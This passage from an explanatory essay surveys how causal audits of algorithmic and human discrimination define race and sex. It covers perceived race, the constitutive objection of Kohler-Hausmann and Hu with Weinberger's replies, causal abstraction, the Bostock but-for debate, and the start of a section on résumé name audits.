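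### Race as the decision-maker sees it

The most popular specification varies the decision-maker's belief about a person's race or sex while holding the person fixed. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of race and sex instead of the traits themselves. The "treatment" occurs when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race, and everything determined before then is treated as background. Gaebler and colleagues used this idea in their prosecutor example.

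This fits much of American discrimination law. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, note that a lawsuit usually concerns what one firm did. An employer who hires on qualifications the job requires is generally not liable if some applicants lack them because of the schools they attended.

Researchers can also use variation in perception without deceiving anyone. Weinberger discusses a 2006 study of traffic stops by Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway, who assumed that police officers can't make out a driver's race at night before stopping the car. A larger racial disparity in stops by day than by night is then evidence that officers take race into account.

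Marcellesi objects that it is arbitrary to replace race with perceived race but not experience with perceived experience. This is a minor problem, since researchers could study perceived experience too. They seldom need to, because an employer who has read a CV usually knows the applicant's experience. Marcellesi also asks whose perception matters when thousands of employers set wages. This is a difficulty in explaining a national pay gap, as Greiner and Rubin acknowledge, but it hardly arises in an audit of one lender.

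Marcellesi's most interesting objection is about what produces the perception of race. An employer who underpays everyone with a certain skin colour because he takes them all to belong to group A will underpay some people outside the group and miss some people in it. Marcellesi would call this discrimination by skin colour, not race, but many people would call it racial discrimination because the employer's reason was racial. The disagreement affects how an auditor should count a white applicant whom a lender refused after mistaking her for Black.

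A more practical limit of the perception approach is that an auditor can't simply relabel the race variable in an existing graph as perceived race. Weinberger considers a graph in which race influences hiring both directly and through qualifications. The employer's perception could explain the direct arrow, but it didn't affect how the applicant acquired her qualifications. Likewise, the COMPAS graph in which race influences prior offences makes no sense if "race" means what someone perceived on the day of the risk assessment.

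The computer program COMPAS does not use race as an input, so changing anyone's perception of a defendant's race at the moment of scoring would not affect any score. The auditor would have to consider how the perceptions of officers and judges had already shaped the defendant's record, or treat inputs such as a postcode as signals of race.

### One component at a time

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) divide race into elements such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can change while the others stay fixed. They recommend studies that either expose decision-makers to a racial cue or compare members of the same group who differ in one element.

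Studies of skin colour show what this approach can miss. Within American racial groups, people with darker skin have less education and lower incomes on average. When researchers adjust for family background or compare siblings, the evidence that skin colour itself causes these gaps becomes patchy. For Black Americans, the results suggest a penalty for being Black that hardly depends on shade. Comparing lighter and darker Black applicants would not detect such a penalty, because both groups face it.

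Weinberger objects that a racial cue is a signal of race, not a part of it. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Dealers pay more for an original than for a near-perfect forgery only because society values originals. No experimenter could turn a forgery into an original, but one could change the evidence of authenticity and measure the effect on the price. That evidence is not part of what makes the painting authentic. In a test for racial discrimination, the experimenter has to change the signal to what it would be if the person's race were different.

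The distinction matters for elements such as dialect. A loan officer who marks down an applicant after a telephone call may have inferred her race, her social class or the region she grew up in. An experiment that varied only the dialect would measure its effect correctly but wouldn't show which of these inferences the officer made.

### The conditions that go with race at birth

In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed that researchers could often avoid hypothetical changes to a person's race. Researchers would instead ask how much of a racial inequality would remain if children of different races were born into families with the same distribution of wealth and education.

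Suppose that two-thirds of white applicants for a loan and one-third of Black applicants come from well-off families, and that a lender approves them at these rates:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| From well-off families | 80% | 74% |
| From poor families | 50% | 44% |
| All applicants | 70% | 54% |

The gap is 16 percentage points. If Black applicants had the same mix of family backgrounds as white applicants and nothing else changed, the lender would approve 64% of them, and a gap of 6 points would remain. The calculation requires the approval rates to reflect the effect of family background, with no hidden common causes, but it doesn't require anyone to imagine a person of another race.

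The remaining 6 points may come from the lender, schools, earlier employers or all three. The other 10 may also be due to discrimination, but against the applicants' parents and grandparents. VanderWeele and Robinson also discussed a stronger interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of a child's physical appearance, the parents' appearance, genetic background and culture. This is closer to what people usually mean by race, but it requires that all of these could in principle be changed and are free of confounding.

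Hanna and colleagues warn against describing any such inequality as an effect of race, because readers may look for the cause in the racial category and not in how society ranks people by it. Many public health researchers now try to measure exposure to racism instead.

The proposals differ in what comes before and after the change:

| What "race" stands for | What changes | When | Place of education | Discrimination it misses |
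|---|---|---|---|---|
| The category a decision-maker perceives | The decision-maker's belief | At first contact | Before the change | By schools and earlier employers; through rules that need no perception of race |
| One component | Skin colour, dialect or neighbourhood | At birth for skin colour, later for the others | After skin colour, before or after the others | Against the whole group regardless of that component |
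| Conditions at birth | The family's wealth and education, or a wider set of conditions | At birth | After the change | Against earlier generations, if it equalises family wealth; it also can't identify who discriminated |

### One loan applicant at three moments

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, give the example of Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000 a year and whose mortgage application an algorithm has rejected. The claim that she would have received the loan with an income of $60,000 has a fairly clear meaning, but the meaning of the claim that she would have received it if she had not been Latina is much less clear.

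Some invented numbers make the difficulty concrete. Suppose that a loan officer handles Nora's case. The officer starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 5 for each year of college, deducts 4 if the applicant seems to be Latina, and approves scores of 65 or more. Nora has two years of college. Suppose also that a biased college cost her one further year and poor schools in a segregated district cost her another. Her score would then depend on when the change took place:

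| When Nora stops being Latina, or seeming so | Years of college | Deduction | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (the actual case) | 2 | 4 | 56 | Refused |
| When she applies for the loan | 2 | 0 | 60 | Refused |
| When she applies to college | 3 | 0 | 65 | Approved |
| At birth | 4 | 0 | 70 | Approved |

If the change happens at the loan application, Nora's education is a fixed background fact. The officer's bias lowered her score by 4 points, but she would not have got the loan even without it. If the change happens at birth, education is a mediator, the effect is 14 points, and she would have got the loan. If the change happens at the college application, her school record is a background fact and her years of college are a mediator.

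An auditor who compared many such applicants with equal education would find a difference of 4 points. This is the whole effect if ethnicity is changed at the loan application, but only the direct effect if it is changed at birth, because another 10 points then run through education. An auditor who means a change at birth but reports the 4 points as "the effect of ethnicity" leaves out most of the effect on Nora. In the law school graph that Kusner and colleagues used, race and sex influence college grades, so the change is at birth or soon after.

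Epidemiologists face the same problem with income and social class. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* treats a family's position at a child's birth as a possible confounder of the relationship between race and health, because earlier history influenced both. The child's own position in adulthood is more likely to be a mediator. Many studies measure only the adult position. Adjusting for it can hide part of the effect of race, but if the measure of class is crude, the estimate for race can also include some of the difference between classes.

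Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe the choice of moment as a trade-off. If the auditor chooses a later moment, more of the measured variables come before the change and can be controlled for, which makes it more plausible that the groups are comparable. But the auditor can no longer detect any earlier discrimination, as when researchers studied police use of force only among people who had been stopped.

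A late starting point can also leave nothing to compare. Rahmattalabi and Xiang give the example of an employer whose female applicants all have doctorates and whose male applicants all have master's degrees. No man and woman have the same education, so the data can't separate the effect of sex from the effect of the degree.

### How records measure race

After choosing a definition, an auditor still needs data that match it. Hanna and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Wendy Roth, distinguish several things a race column might contain, including the identity a person would give in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race other people take them to be, the race they think other people take them to be, and physical features such as skin colour. For a study of racial profiling, the relevant measure is what an officer could see, while a ticked box is better suited to a study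 of disease rates.

These measures can differ greatly. The US National Center for Health Statistics compared the race recorded on death certificates from 1999 to 2011 with the race the same people had reported in earlier surveys. The race on the certificate differed for about 40% of American Indians and Alaska Natives, but the certificates were highly accurate for Black and white people. A funeral director usually fills in the race after asking a relative or looking at the body.

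COMPAS, the most studied dataset in the field, uses Broward County records that classify defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists who obtained the records, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned these labels. Police forces may ask people their race, copy other state records or rely on an officer's impression. The sociologist Pamela Oliver has found that one person's race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction. So nobody can tell whether an audit of COMPAS estimates the effect of perceived race or of something else.

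The categories also change. In 1960 the US census began asking people to state their own race, which interviewers had previously recorded. A federal directive of 1977 set five standard groups, including Hispanic. A 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity separate from race and allowed people to choose more than one race.

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget merged the two questions again and added a Middle Eastern or North African category for people whom the 1997 standard had counted as white. Agencies originally had until March 2029 to adopt the new categories. In 2025 the office gave them six more months, and by the end of that year it was reviewing the revision. Auditors will meanwhile use files from before and after the change, in which "white" refers to different groups of people.

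People's answers also change. When researchers linked the 2000 and 2010 census records of 162 million people, 9.8 million had a different race or Hispanic origin recorded in 2010. Some of these answers may have changed only because another member of the household filled in the form.

Interviewers in a long-running American survey changed how they classified the race of about a fifth of respondents at least once over 19 years. They were more likely to classify a person as Black after that person lost a job, and as white after that person married. Respondents' own answers changed in similar ways. Critics reply that random recording errors could explain much of this pattern.

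Either explanation is a problem for an audit. Random errors mix the groups together, which usually makes a measured gap too small. If the pattern is real, unemployment influences recorded race, so recorded race is not a root of the graph even if race at birth is. Hanna and colleagues also cite evidence that being arrested affects how people identify racially. In a criminal justice dataset, race and prior arrests might then each affect the other, which a causal graph does not allow.

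### Race estimated from names and addresses

Many files contain no race column at all. American lenders generally may not ask about race except on mortgage applications, so regulators estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method multiplies two figures from the census:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race).

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in a certain neighbourhood. The probability that someone with this surname who lives in this neighbourhood is Black is 0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

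Large sums can depend on such estimates. In 2013, Ally, a company that finances car loans, agreed to pay $80 million in damages over higher interest rates for an estimated 235,000 minority borrowers. Regulators had used this kind of method to identify those borrowers.

Even correct probabilities of race can give the wrong disparity. Suppose that two neighbourhoods each supply 1,000 loan applicants. North is 80% Black and 20% white, South is the reverse, and surnames give no further information about race. One lender approves 50% of applicants from North and 70% from South, whatever their race. A second lender ignores the address and approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants.

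| Gap in approval rates between white and Black applicants | Lender that goes by neighbourhood | Lender that goes by race |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 12 points | 20 points |
| Counting each applicant as the likelier race | 20 points | 12 points |
| Counting each applicant in proportion to the probabilities | 12 points | 7.2 points |

Both ways of counting put the lenders in the wrong order. A regulator would pursue the lender that based its decisions on neighbourhood and might overlook the one that discriminated directly. The proportional method gives the right answer only if race is unrelated to approval among people with the same surname and address. This condition fails whenever a loan officer responds to an applicant's face, which is the kind of discrimination the perception approach was designed to detect.

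### What a column for sex records

Most audit datasets record sex with two values. The entry may come from a birth certificate, an identity document, a form the person filled in or a clerk's guess. These sources usually agree, but not for everyone, and the rules for recording sex can change. From 2021 the US State Department let people choose the sex marker on their passports. In 2025 the Trump administration required passports to show sex at birth, and that November the Supreme Court allowed it to enforce the rule while a legal challenge continued. The same entry in two passports may therefore record different facts about their holders.

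When sex stands for biology, the values "male" and "female" may be too crude. Richardson (2022), in *Sex Contextualism*, describes researchers at the University of Alabama who found that female mice survived infected wounds without treatment. When they repeated the experiment, the untreated females died. By chance, the first group had been at the point in their cycle when oestrogen is highest, and the second at a point when it is low. A causal model with sex as the only biological variable would have fitted only one of the two experiments. The team later proposed oestrogen injections for wounded soldiers of both sexes. Richardson concludes that researchers should decide what "sex" means separately for each experiment, and that comparing males with females is sometimes the wrong comparison.

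The same column can also reflect social differences. Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025), in *Sex in the medical machine*, examined three attempts to build separate Alzheimer's algorithms for men and women. They argue that readers are likely to take sex in such models for a biological cause, even when the developers intended only to predict the disease. An arrow from sex to a memory test score could stand for the effect of hormones, but also for that of the schooling many women of an older generation missed, and a health service would respond very differently to each.

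In a hiring audit, sex usually stands for how an employer saw the applicant. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that if the data record only men and women, the auditor has to assume that the employer treats non-binary applicants the same as others with the same recorded sex. Suppose instead that the employer rejects all non-binary applicants and treats everyone else equally. If the file lists as many men as women, and half of the non-binary applicants are recorded under each sex, the rejections lower both groups' hiring rates by the same amount, and the audit finds no effect of sex.

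## The objection that social categories cannot be separated from their supposed effects

Every way of specifying a change of race or sex holds something else about the person constant. A study of perceived race, for example, changes the employer's belief about the applicant's race but keeps the applicant's qualifications the same. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that much of what auditors hold constant is part of what race and sex are. If they are right, a causal audit would still be flawed even with better data and a better causal graph.

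### The argument in steps

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, made the case for race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied it to sex a year later. In shortened form, the argument is as follows:

1. A person suffers discrimination on grounds of race or sex only if race or sex caused the person's worse treatment.
2. A causal model can measure that effect only if it is modular, meaning that one of its mechanisms can change while the others stay as they are.
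3. Race and sex are social categories, and some of the features that causal graphs show as their effects help to make them the categories they are.
4. Changing those features therefore changes the category, so a model that treats the two as separate variables is not modular.
5. Such models therefore cannot represent discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the argument is a reason to give up the causal definition of discrimination in step 1. Her objection differs from Holland's point that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. She accepts that such disguises can get around the practical problem Holland raises. But a disguise changes only the signs of race, and she thinks race consists of much more than its signs.

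### Modularity

The Berkeley model has one equation for an applicant's choice of department and another for the committee's admission decision. To separate direct from indirect effects, the auditor changes the department equation and leaves the admission equation as it is. *Modularity* is the assumption that, in the real process too, how applicants choose departments could change without changing how the committee decides.

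Suppose a mathematics committee thinks of mathematics as a subject for men, and this lowers a woman's chance of admission by 10 percentage points. An auditor asks what would happen if women applied to mathematics as often as men. The auditor's model changes women's applications but keeps the 10-point penalty. But a few years of equal applications might change the committee's idea of mathematics and remove the penalty. The model's answer would then be wrong, even if its equations for applications and admissions fitted the original data perfectly.

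The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raised a similar problem with machines. She argued that the equations for gas flow through a carburettor depend on one another, so nobody can change one relationship and leave the rest alone. Pearl replied that a model can include an intervention for which no physical tool exists. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that a tool would not help with social categories. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties, and they think changing a social category can likewise produce a different category.

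### Catholicism and the pope

A *constitutive relation* holds between a thing and the features that make it what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break because the rock exists independently of the breakage and comes before it. The atoms in a water molecule don't cause the molecule in this way, because the molecule is those atoms bonded together.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the distinction with Catholicism. To find out whether an employer discriminates against Catholics, an auditor might draw a graph with separate variables for being Catholic, attending Sunday Mass, and believing in papal infallibility. The arrows could run from being Catholic to the beliefs and practices, or the other way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think both graphs are mistaken, because it isn't clear what being Catholic would mean apart from such beliefs and practices.

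The question "Why is John Catholic?" therefore has two kinds of answer. One is that his parents raised him in the Church, which is a cause. The other is that he holds certain beliefs and goes to Mass, which is what being Catholic consists of.

If the graph were modular, an intervention could send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass on Sundays without changing any other arrow, including the one from being Catholic to the employer's decision. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this would alter what "Catholic" means, so there is no reason to expect employers to respond as before. They recognise that individuals vary, and give the example of Clara, a Catholic who rejects the pope and has not attended Mass since she was six. But the papacy is still part of Catholicism even though Clara rejects it.

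The example is complicated by the fact that the Church made papal infallibility a dogma only in 1870, many centuries after the first Catholics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim only that if infallibility is constitutive, it isn't modular. But a category can evidently survive a change in one of its constitutive features. How much such a change would affect employers is partly an empirical question.

### Sex and choice of department

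Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about the arrow from sex to department. Drawing the arrow assumes that sex is separate from the pattern in which more men than women apply to mathematics. They describe mathematics as "a male-y thing" and think the pattern is part of what sex means in this society, along with the expectations that lead girls and boys towards different careers.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support this with a comparison to attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would call for a law against earlobe discrimination. Such a law would make sense if schools steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics and employers paid them less. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social arrangements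 around sex, which a causal graph lists as effects of sex.

The comparison is good evidence about why societies protect some categories and not others, but weaker evidence about what the categories are. The social arrangements could explain why sex discrimination is especially harmful even if those arrangements were effects of sex.

Kohler-Hausmann's example of pregnancy is more convincing. An employer dismisses a pregnant woman and says he has nothing against her pregnancy but can't provide the physical accommodations she needs. An auditor who held the need for accommodations constant would find no effect of pregnancy. But needing them is part of being pregnant, so the auditor would have removed what the audit was meant to detect.

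### One applicant or the whole society

The pregnancy example works because the same woman is pregnant and needs accommodations at the same time. Choice of department is different, because a woman's sex was recorded long before she chose, and applying to mathematics does not make her less of a woman. If departments help to constitute sex at all, they do so through a pattern across millions of people, which one applicant's choice barely changes.

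An auditor can therefore ask whether a committee would have admitted a particular woman if she had been a man applying to the same department, without imagining a society in which mathematics is no longer associated with men. The average of these individual effects may differ from the effect of changing everyone at once. Vaccine researchers make the same distinction, since vaccinating one person does little to stop an epidemic that vaccinating everyone may end.

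Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that individual cases matter to researchers only as evidence about general causal relationships. This is a good objection to an auditor who uses the Berkeley model to predict what would happen if all women chose departments as men do. It is weaker against an auditor who wants to know how last year's committee treated its applicants.

Passing as a member of another race poses a further difficulty for the claim that social treatment is part of race. *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science* (Weinberger 2024) discusses the philosopher Ron Mallon's work on passing. Someone who passes as white is treated as white people are without being white by that society's standards. Passing makes sense only if the criteria for a person's race, such as ancestry, differ from the signs that others use to guess it. If race consisted of the treatment, successful passing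 would change the person's race.

The view that social treatment is part of race has the advantage of explaining why it makes no sense to ask whether Cleopatra was African American, since her society had no such category. Mallon concludes that no single account of race can meet all the demands philosophers make of one.

### Whether discrimination is a causal notion

Kohler-Hausmann would replace the causal definition of discrimination with a moral one. The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term *thick ethical concept* for a word that both describes an action and judges it. Applying "chivalry", for example, requires knowing a good deal about a particular society, whereas "bad" only judges. Kohler-Hausmann thinks "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept. On her definition, an action is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable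 way. To apply this definition, an auditor would need an account of the category and a theory of fair treatment, both of which she deliberately leaves to others.

Weinberger replies that anti-discrimination law depends on claims about causation. An American employer may usually turn down an applicant out of personal dislike, but not because of her race. If he would have turned her down whatever her race, her claim of racial discrimination is much weaker. This supports a modest version of the causal premise, in which causation by race is necessary for direct discrimination but does not by itself make the treatment wrong. Kohler-Hausmann's examples show that we must still ask whether the treatment was wrong, but they don't show that we can skip asking whether race caused it.

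### Changing the signals of race

Weinberger also denies that a test for discrimination has to separate race from everything that constitutes it. The experimenter can change a *signal* of race without changing race itself, as in his example of the forged painting.

Weinberger's argument uses an imaginary society from Kohler-Hausmann's article. Its Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann says that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would misunderstand this society, because people are deferring to a rank and not to a piece of clothing. Weinberger agrees, but points out that lending a cape and stick to a commoner is a good test of whether people treat the two ranks differently. The test works because people take the cape as evidence of rank, even if there is more to rank than a cape.

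In a signal manipulation, the experimenter replaces a signal typical of one social category, such as a name on a résumé, with a signal typical of another, and measures the change in the outcome. The person's category stays the same, but the experiment relies on the audience to treat the new signal as evidence of the other category. An ordinary intervention, by contrast, cuts a variable off from its causes, so that its value carries no information about them.

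Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but denies that they do so by isolating an effect of race. In her view, they persuade people who already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. Weinberger notes that the disagreement may therefore make little difference to how researchers design these experiments.

The objection matters more when the signals of a social category are hard to list. Kohler-Hausmann describes a bad test of sex discrimination in which a man and a woman attend job interviews wearing the same dress. A fair comparison would also change the clothes, and then perhaps the applicants' voices and gestures.

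The same problem arose in a theatrical experiment after the first presidential debate of 2016. Academics commissioned a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many spectators reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to Clinton herself, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People judge a man's smile and a woman's smile differently, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. The spectators' reactions therefore may not be evidence that Clinton had not suffered from sexism.

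Weinberger concedes that if the list of signals has no natural end, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man becomes hard to distinguish from asking how society treats male and female politicians in general. He thinks that in such cases the claim that sex caused the treatment has no clear meaning. His reply therefore supports narrow tests, such as tests with written applications, much more than it supports an audit that models a change of race at birth and its effects over a person's whole life.

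### When a perception of race includes other beliefs

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend their objection to studies of perceived race. These studies usually define the effect as

E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)],

where Y is a decision such as whether to charge a suspect, b and w mean that the prosecutor perceives the suspect as Black or white, and x stands for everything about the case other than race. The formula assumes that the researcher can tell which of the prosecutor's beliefs belong to x.

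Suppose a prosecutor sees that a suspect is Black and assumes, without other evidence, that he is poor. This assumption raises the chance of a charge by 10 percentage points, and the perception of race raises it by another 5 points in other ways. The total effect of perceiving race is 15 points, but a researcher who held the prosecutor's belief about poverty constant would report only 5.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many researchers want to measure both the full effect of perceiving race and the treatment that the law forbids at once. These may be different quantities. A researcher who removes the 10 points needs a moral or legal reason for thinking that the prosecutor may act on that belief. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers should state and defend such assumptions, not that tests of discrimination are impossible.

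This claim is weaker than the conclusion of the 2020 paper, and more persuasive. In the example, a researcher can calculate both numbers, but it is hard to decide which one to call discrimination.

### Race as a summary of other features

In 2025 the philosophers Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard proposed a way to treat race as a cause while accepting that other features constitute it. They use *causal abstraction*, a method for relating a detailed causal model to a simpler one.

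Their introductory example is a bird that pecks at red things. In a detailed model, the cause of pecking is the exact shade of an object. In a simpler model, the cause is whether the object is red. An *alignment* connects the models by matching each variable in the simpler model to one or more variables in the detailed one, with a rule for translating their values:

| Shade in the detailed model | Translation | Does the bird peck? |
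|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Red | Yes |
| Crimson | Red | Yes |
| Navy | Not red | No |
| Lime | Not red | No |

The simpler model is *causally consistent* with the detailed one if it doesn't matter whether an intervention comes before or after the translation. If t is the translation rule, then for every shade s,

t(result of setting the shade to s) = result of setting the colour to t(s).

Painting an object crimson makes the bird peck. If we translate "crimson" into "red" and set the colour to "red" in the simpler model, we get the same result. If the bird pecked at scarlet but not at crimson, setting the colour to "red" would have no single result, so the simpler model would fail.

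Being scarlet is a way of being red, not a cause of it. With scarlet in one model and red in the other, the constitutive relation holds between the two models, and the relations within each model are causal. Because neither model contains both variables, nobody has to change one while holding the other fixed, and both models can be modular.

The same method can apply to race if the detailed model includes features such as ancestry, appearance, name and neighbourhood. The alignment defines which combinations count as being Black or white in a particular society, so modellers have to make explicit any assumption about how that society constructs race. Race can then be a cause of worse treatment in the simpler model.

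Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have shown that an auditor shouldn't put a category and its constituents in one graph as cause and effect. But the auditor can correct that mistake by moving the constituents to another level, and can still use a causal model. This is a good answer to the claim that constitutive relations rule out causal models.

### One change of race, several changes underneath

An auditor who adopts this method still has to choose the alignment, and the choice can determine the verdict. Suppose that a lender refuses everyone who lives in the east of a city and approves everyone from the west, whatever they look like. Of the Black applicants, 80% live in the east, compared with 20% of the white applicants. The effect on refusals of changing an applicant from white to Black depends on what changes underneath:

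| What changes with race | Refusals if white | Refusals if Black | Effect of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, with the neighbourhood held constant | Same as now | Same as now | 0 points |
| Appearance, and neighbourhood in its present proportions | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Appearance, and neighbourhood to the most common one for the group | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

All three results follow from the same facts about the lender. If race covers both appearance and neighbourhood, then "Black" includes people in the east, whom the lender refuses, and people in the west, whom it approves. Setting an applicant's race to "Black" therefore has no single result, and causal consistency fails, as it would for a bird that pecked at only one shade of red. The auditor has to specify the change more exactly to restore consistency.

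The 60-point figure is also the raw gap in refusals between the two groups. If an auditor lets everything associated with race change along with it, the causal effect equals the difference that a demographic parity check would find, and the causal model adds nothing.

Facts can help with the choice. An auditor might discover that the lender drew its boundary to exclude Black residents, or that houses in the east flood every spring. But the choice also depends on the moral question of whether a lender may refuse a whole neighbourhood.

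In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used total cholesterol to show that an intervention on a summary variable can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, one of which raises the risk of heart disease while another is associated with lower risk. Raising a patient's total by 10 units could therefore have different effects, depending on which kind increased. Medical researchers solved this problem by measuring the kinds separately, but there is no agreed list of components for race.

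The philosopher Alexander Tolbert argues for a more cautious conclusion, agnosticism about whether race is a cause, because the problems of selecting a suitable variable for race leave the question open. This agnosticism is reasonable about race in general but harder to maintain about a narrowly defined change, such as showing one lender the same application with a different photograph.

### Moral judgements in the choice of model

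Hu's later work argues that moral judgements affect the causal analysis itself, as well as how people use it. Her article *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, which the online directory PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, argues that for categories such as race and sex, what causes what depends partly on moral and political facts. Her 2025 article on sex discrimination argues that attempts to settle whether sex caused a decision end up assuming the answer.

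Hu (2026) develops the argument in *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, a February draft of a book chapter that she describes as very rough. She argues against the idea that experts can first establish what race causes without making moral assumptions, and then leave the public to decide which effects are wrong.

One approach defines discrimination as whatever effect of race remains when everything else is held constant. Hu's earlier essay in Phenomenal World showed that a longer list of mediators can shrink a direct effect, and the draft takes up the extreme case. An employer's hostility towards Black applicants is a step between their race and his decision, so an auditor who held it constant along with everything else would find no discrimination by an openly racist employer. To avoid this absurd result, the auditor needs some prior idea of which effects to keep.

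Hu's main example of such a choice is a company that hires mostly through recommendations from its employees, in a society where people's friends tend to be of their own race. The auditor should let access to these networks change with race if it is part of how race affects hiring, but hold it constant if it is a separate factor that happens to be correlated with race. Hu argues that data alone can't settle which it is, and that the answer reflects a view about which sources of racial inequality matter and who is responsible for them.

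Hu worries that experts will make these choices for everyone else. Studies of police stops often hold an officer's suspicion constant, which assumes that it is acceptable for officers to act on their suspicion and that it is distinct from their perception of race. A member of the public who disagrees would have to find those assumptions in a technical analysis before anyone took the objection seriously. The legal scholar James Greiner thinks judges and laypeople can discuss the critical choices as intelligently as statisticians can, but Hu doubts they will often have the opportunity.

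Hu's argument is strong against an auditor who reports a single number as "the effect of race", but it doesn't show that the number itself is a moral judgement. In the lending example, people who disagree completely about neighbourhoods can accept all three calculations, because the lender's behaviour determined each answer even though the choice of question depended on values. Her point is harder to answer when rival models fit the same data, because an auditor's political views may then influence which model seems plausible.

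### The but-for test in *Bostock*

The US Supreme Court faced such a choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Clayton County, Georgia, dismissed Gerald Bostock after he joined a gay softball league. Federal law forbids employers to dismiss people because of sex but doesn't mention sexual orientation. The Court had to decide whether dismissing a man for being gay counts as dismissing him because of his sex.

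Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a six-to-three majority, applied the *but-for test*, under which a factor is a cause of an outcome if changing that factor alone would have changed the outcome. He compared a man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men. If an employer dismisses only the man, his sex is a cause of the dismissal.

Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that this comparison changes two things, the employee's sex and the employee's sexual orientation. He considered an employer with four otherwise identical employees:

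| Employee | Attracted to | Sexual orientation | Dismissed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Gay | Yes |
| Woman | Men | Straight | No |
| Woman | Women | Gay | Yes |
| Man | Women | Straight | No |

The two employees who lose their jobs share an orientation but differ in their sex and in the sex they are attracted to. If the gay man had been a gay woman, the employer would still have dismissed him.

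Both calculations are correct. In this table, any two of the three characteristics determine the third, so changing an employee's sex also changes one of the other two. Gorsuch held constant the sex to which the employee is attracted, while Alito held orientation constant. Even a perfect record of the employer's decisions would not show which of them was right.

Gorsuch argued that an employer can't discriminate by sexual orientation without taking sex into account, because orientation is defined by reference to sex. He added that an employer who dismisses both gay men and lesbians has broken the law twice, even if men and women lose their jobs at the same rate. Both arguments are about what the law protects, and they support his choice of comparison better than the but-for test does alone.

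Kohler-Hausmann and two co-authors discussed this legal question in 2020, and Weinberger agrees that Kohler-Hausmann's objection succeeds here. The choice between the comparisons depends on whether sexual orientation belongs to the social category of sex and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination.

The but-for test isn't the only legal standard. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that the same federal statute also covers decisions in which sex was one motivating factor among others. An audit that finds no but-for effect would therefore not necessarily clear an employer.

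### What an auditor should report

If the objection succeeds in full, an auditor can't use the Berkeley graph to divide the admissions gap into direct and indirect effects of sex, because the graph separates sex from something that helps constitute it. Counterfactual fairness would have no clear meaning either. The auditor could still report the admission rates for men and women, overall and by department. But these would be descriptions, and calling any difference between them discrimination would require a moral argument about what the university owed its applicants.

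Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest *constitutive diagrams*, which would show how social practices make up a category. These could help people argue about whether department choice is part of the category of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no procedure for calculating anything from such a diagram, so it could not replace the numerical part of an audit.

If the objection fails, the auditor may use the causal model but must still specify what changes with race or sex and what stays the same. In the Berkeley admissions data, treating department choice as part of sex leaves the whole gap, while treating it as a separate mediator removes or reverses the gap. An auditor who reports only one of these results takes a position on whether women's choice of department is the university's concern.

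## Audits that change the name on an application

Weinberger's defence of signal manipulation works best for written applications, where a researcher can change one signal of race and keep everything else the same. In a *name audit*, researchers send comparable applications under names that people associate with different groups, and compare the responses. Because the applicants are fictitious, the researchers don't need a causal graph of how they got their qualifications.

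### Two experiments on American employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales and office jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked them by asking people in Chicago which race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed the check, although Black parents chose them far more often than white parents did.

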